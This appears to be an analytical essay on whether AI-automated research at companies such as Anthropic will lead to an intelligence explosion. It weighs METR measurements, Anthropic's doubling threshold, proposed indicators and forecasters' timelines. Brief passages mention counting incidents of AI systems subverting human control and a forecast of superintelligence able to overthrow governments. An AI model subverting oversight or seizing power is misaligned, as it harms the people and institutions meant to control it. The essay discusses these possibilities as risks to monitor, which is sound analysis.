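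People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In the 2025 trial, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The slowdown is weak evidence about agents in late 2026, because the models in the trial were much weaker. METR's more recent pilot compared Claude Fable 5 with an older model, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it.

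In surveys, workers report larger gains in speed than in the value of their work. In a May survey by METR (2026), technical workers reported working a median of three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. On one version of the value question, they put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. Even by their own estimates, the gain is growing steadily rather than explosively, and METR warns that the estimates may be too high.

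In October, Anthropic's staff reported a far larger speedup, about 12 times on average, in Slack polls where they voted with emoji. This is close to Cotra's estimate of 10. But Brinsa points out that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and that people can feel much faster in their own work while the company's models improve only twice as fast.

The wording of the productivity question matters a great deal. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposes a stricter version: would Anthropic be equally happy with no AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour? If so, AI gives the company a fourfold "serial labor acceleration". Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level when its staff first reported a fourfold gain.

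### The companies' own figures on automation

Anthropic estimates that AI led 26% of the company's research in August 2026, which is the closest public measure to the table's third row. But Anthropic's own models provided the ratings, and a share is hard to translate into a speed.

If AI had taken over 26% of the old work and done it instantly, while people did the other 74% at their usual pace, research would be 1.35 times as fast. But AI also helps people with the work they still lead, so the gain could be larger. It could also be much smaller. Redwood Research objects that AI's share of the work doesn't account for changes in what work a company does. Suppose people do 100 units of work and AI adds 35 units of low-value work that nobody would otherwise have done. AI's share is then 26%, even though it has replaced no human work.

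Scores on particular tasks can also rise much faster than the pace of research. In one test, Anthropic has each new model speed up some training code. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. The score rose about 17-fold in 11 months, but the company's overall pace did not rise nearly as much.

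An explosion with fixed compute would require each experiment to become much more informative. OpenAI's counts of tokens and experiments per researcher don't measure this, and nobody has published a figure for progress per unit of experiment compute.

### Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress

Anthropic's safety policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, the company reaches the threshold when two conditions hold:

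- It observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were no longer capturing improvements. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report came closer to a doubling, with a central estimate of just under 2 times, although the company thought this more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

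In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Around the same time, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

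The evidence can't settle this, because METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below 2. The baseline is also open to dispute. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered, while METR's is a period that may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. A faster baseline would lower the ratio.

Tadepalli's argument bears on the second condition. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9 times that rate. If AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. If it supplied 44%, it would have raised the pace to about 1.4 times. A company would therefore say it had reached the threshold if it read "plausibly due to AI" loosely, but not if it subtracted the contribution of research compute.

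The threshold makes more sense as a trigger for precautions than as proof that an explosion has begun, since a one-off doubling of the pace is enough to cross it. If every doubling takes 76% as long as the last, the rate of progress passes twice its starting level after about three doublings, or ten and a half months, and reaches ten times its starting level less than seven months after that. A company that waited for a year of sustained data before acting would have little time left.

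### Better indicators and experiments

Before its work at Anthropic began, METR had asked for earlier warning signs. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR recommended better surveys and other evidence that would show changes sooner.

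Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI leads, how well people oversee their agents and how they allocate compute. Anthropic also promises independent evaluators inside the company. The compute figures could help settle Tadepalli's dispute with METR if they separated experiments from training. But companies may find compute the hardest to disclose. Halfway through METR's assessment, Anthropic withdrew one planned check, on how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

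Alan Chan and colleagues proposed a wider set of indicators in March 2026. One is the share of research spending that goes on capital, such as compute, rather than on staff, which should rise if AI replaces research labour. Another is how researchers spend their time. A company whose staff have moved from writing code to choosing experiments has automated one part of research, and the tasks that still take up their time are the parts that remain. Chan and colleagues also suggested counting the incidents in which AI systems subvert human control, because faster research is more dangerous if oversight can't keep up.

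These indicators would show how far automation has gone, but not whether extra AI labour can replace scarce compute. Much of the case for a software explosion depends on whether it can. Ho and Whitfill argue that finding out requires experiments, since past data can't separate the effects of the two inputs. A basic experiment would give similar teams different amounts of compute for the same research problem and compare their progress.

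The formula for the elasticity of substitution, σ, shows how large the differences would need to be. This table gives a team's output compared with an ordinary team's, if labour and compute matter equally at the outset:

| Change to the team | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the labour | 1.33× | 1.41× | 1.46× |
| A tenth of the compute | 0.18× | 0.32× | 0.43× |
| A hundredth of the compute | 0.02× | 0.10× | 0.30× |

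Cutting a team's compute distinguishes the three cases much better than doubling its labour, which barely separates them, and it costs less. If a team with a hundredth of the usual compute made 30% as much progress as normal, researchers would be good substitutes for chips. If it made 2% as much, a million automated researchers would soon be waiting for experiments to finish.

Such a trial would take little compute with small models, but the methods that work best at scale might not show an advantage in small models. Some of the teams would therefore have to work with models close in size to the largest ones, and only a few companies have the chips for that.

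## How likely forecasters think a sudden jump is

Nobody has run such a trial, so estimates of the probability of a sudden jump rely on judgement. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast from late November, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, put the chance above 50%. Unusually, both estimates are for the same event.

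### What the forecasts are about

Automated research would bring superintelligence suddenly only if AI took over AI research, progress then sped up a great deal, and the gains spread to nearly every field. Two people who both give a 60% chance that AI takes over AI research by the end of 2028 can still disagree widely about the chance of the whole sequence. If one gives the later steps 80% and 90%, the total is 43%, and if the other gives them 40% and 50%, it is 12%. Forethought's 60% chance of three years of progress in one year covers only the middle step, because its simulation starts after AI has taken over the research.

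The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, names several separate milestones. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. This is a slightly lower bar than superintelligence, because a narrow lead over the experts is enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, points out that some people's dates refer to a different milestone, such as the point after which human decisions no longer affect the outcome.

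### The forecasts of November 2026

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which changed many forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is the AI Futures Project's latest forecast. Its forecasters all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. They assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

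METR's figures imply that AI has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model had given less than a 4% chance of that speedup by November. When they keep only the simulated futures that match the new figure, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date is the least trustworthy because a model that gave the current speedup such a low probability may well be wrong about how AI speeds up research, in which case the few simulations that match are a poor guide to what follows.

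Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who hosted the debate, changed his mind at about the same time. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

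Paul Christiano, who defended the gradualist view in 2018, gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). His 2018 estimate was also one in three, but it was for a fast takeoff at any date, measured by economic growth.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Assumption that moves it most |
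|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | AI caused most of Anthropic's speed-up |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | somewhat under 50% in 2027 | how quickly the speed-up compounds |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | skill at AI research soon leads to skill elsewhere |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 | AI research is as easy to check as mathematics |
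| Christiano | superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year | no slowdown |
| Kokotajlo | explosion producing AI better than any expert | over 50% before 2029 | AI takes over AI research in 2027 or soon after |
| Erdil | the same explosion | about 20% before 2029 | software can improve enormously on fixed chips and data |
| Erdil | full automation | median 2040 | there is no early explosion |

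Erdil's two forecasts are consistent, but together they imply an unusual pattern. If full automation has a 20% chance of arriving before 2029 through an explosion and a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, the probability is about ten percentage points a year at first and under three a year afterwards. This implies that if the loop doesn't lead to an explosion soon, automation will have to wait for slower gains in chips, data and the rest of the economy. In the conversation, Erdil put the chance of an explosion at 10–20% over three years, a little lower than in Patel's summary.

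Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR measured only the automation of AI research. If someone already believed that AI would get stuck for lack of data in other fields once AI research was automated, METR's report gives them no reason to change their mind. This seems right, so METR's report should change forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher much more than forecasts of superintelligence.

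### What larger panels expect

Larger groups of forecasters have given much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, economists and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence. The institute defined this as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

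The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

Different definitions can't explain why the panel's dates are later than the AI Futures Project's. The panel was asked about AI that matches a top-10% professional, which is a lower standard than the best expert in the world. But the survey came before METR's report and this year's burst of results in mathematics, so the panel may now expect earlier dates.

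The average expert on the panel predicted that 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. People have misquoted this as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, and the institute has corrected that wording, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who felt certain that progress would be slow could still have answered 23% if they expected that share of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

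Studies specifically about AI-driven acceleration have been small. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 8 experts and 10 superforecasters in 2025. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites two interview studies, one with 8 participants and one with 5.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. They later raised this to about 75%, and in August their group's estimate was 70–90%. At 75%, the events the scenario places in 2027 would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

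In the scenario, the best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified reached 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The overall figure depends on how one combines the measures, and other averages in the February review were as high as 84%.

By November, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. That lead depends on METR's guess about how much of Anthropic's speed-up came from AI, and it would shrink or disappear under Tadepalli's lower estimate.

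The group's own forecasts have moved both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had slipped to late 2029 by the start of 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put it at mid-2028, and in August it moved up again, to November 2027.

A simple calculation in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shows why such dates are unstable. If AI makes coders U times as fast, the calculation assumes that U − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's central values were 2 for U in August, 20 for an Automated Coder, and five months for the doubling time, which gives

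5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

or May 2028. If AI made coders only 1.2 times as fast in August, the date moves to May 2029. If the doubling time was 3.5 months, it moves to November 2027. Nobody knows either number well enough to choose between these dates. Using the same full model, the three authors arrived at medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, and Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

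### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view behind most of these forecasts, that AI is like a separate species. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that calling AI normal doesn't mean that it is unimportant or that its development is easy to predict.

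In September 2026, Narayanan applied this view to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI leads. He argued that a company can automate its tasks without automating the whole process, and can automate the process without making faster progress. He gave the example of software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They release new versions somewhat faster, but they still need human engineers, and it is unclear whether their products have become much better for users. He expects the same in research, with AI taking over any task that people can specify and people doing the work in between, which is hard to describe but essential.

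This is a good reason not to treat 100% on Anthropic's graph as the start of an explosion. It is a weaker reason to expect the human bottleneck to last, because companies are also trying to train AI to do the work in between. Narayanan accepts that agents may soon overcome their present weaknesses in creativity and judgement. He also treats research loops that run without people as possible, since he thinks regulators should pay particular attention to them.

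### The track record

Forecasters have more often underestimated AI's test scores than overestimated them. Open Philanthropy found this pattern in older forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, though people there overestimated the growth of compute. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, mostly early in their careers, who expected transformative AI fairly soon. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the expert panel's forecasts from late 2025.

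| What people forecast | Source | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics, end of 2025 | Epoch AI | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | Epoch AI | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity, end of 2025 | Epoch AI | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Epoch AI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), programming, 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | 14% | at least 33% |

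The last result came within weeks of the survey and matched the experts' median forecast for 2030. But the score was 5 out of 15 problems, so each problem was worth almost seven percentage points. In spring 2026 the panel's experts expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

The panel's least accurate forecast was about mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, about a year after the forecast.

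Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Ryan Greenblatt had thought that 50% time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. Erdil, who had expected a longer wait, has shortened his timeline. A 2025 interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, and his median for full automation is now 14 years away.

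This record is a good reason to move the dates in slow forecasts earlier, especially for work that a computer can check. It is much weaker evidence for a sudden jump, since fast but steady progress would also have beaten those forecasts. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better on the 2025 questions than people who expected it later. No one has a track record of predicting intelligence explosions, because none has ever happened.

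### Where the disagreements come from

Much of the dispute is about whether AI labour can stand in for large experiments. Tadepalli had once suggested that AI might make each Anthropic researcher seven times as fast, but he now finds this implausible because Anthropic would then prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the latest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. By Greenblatt's formula, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45, that makes researchers

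(1/0.7)^(0.45/0.55) ≈ 1.3

times as fast. The true gain from AI is larger, because GPT-5.2 was already useful, but it is hard to get from there to seven.

Patel and his critics disagree about how much automatic checks can cover. He argues that AI research suits today's systems even better than mathematics does, because companies want whatever improves training and don't need a deep theory of why it works. He says the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas, which is the kind of search that AI does well. Cindy Wu replied that most of the work is defining a measure that a system can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel suggests measures such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general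 relativity. These would be hard to fake. The relativity test would also be easy to check, but it would use a great deal of compute because each attempt would require training a new model.

Kokotajlo and Erdil differ mainly over the returns to research effort. Erdil doubts that the evidence supports a feedback loop that runs for many orders of magnitude on a fixed supply of chips, and Naam thinks the loop is far too weak to sustain itself. Kokotajlo expects a large acceleration once AI takes over the research, and thinks weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data will then disappear fairly quickly. As evidence for the sceptical side, Tadepalli notes that Google DeepMind caught up with its rivals' public models this autumn, although its own reports show less automation of research than METR found at Anthropic. If AI labour were already decisive, Google should have fallen further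 behind, unless its rivals are holding back much stronger models.

Real-world delays matter most for the latest forecast dates. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, thinks AI will be superhuman at engineering within a few years without becoming very different in kind. In the 2025 interview, Erdil and Besiroglu compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more powerful engines. Patel says GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't do his video editor's job. He expects a year of automated research to close that gap, while Erdil's median date for full automation leaves 14 years to close it.
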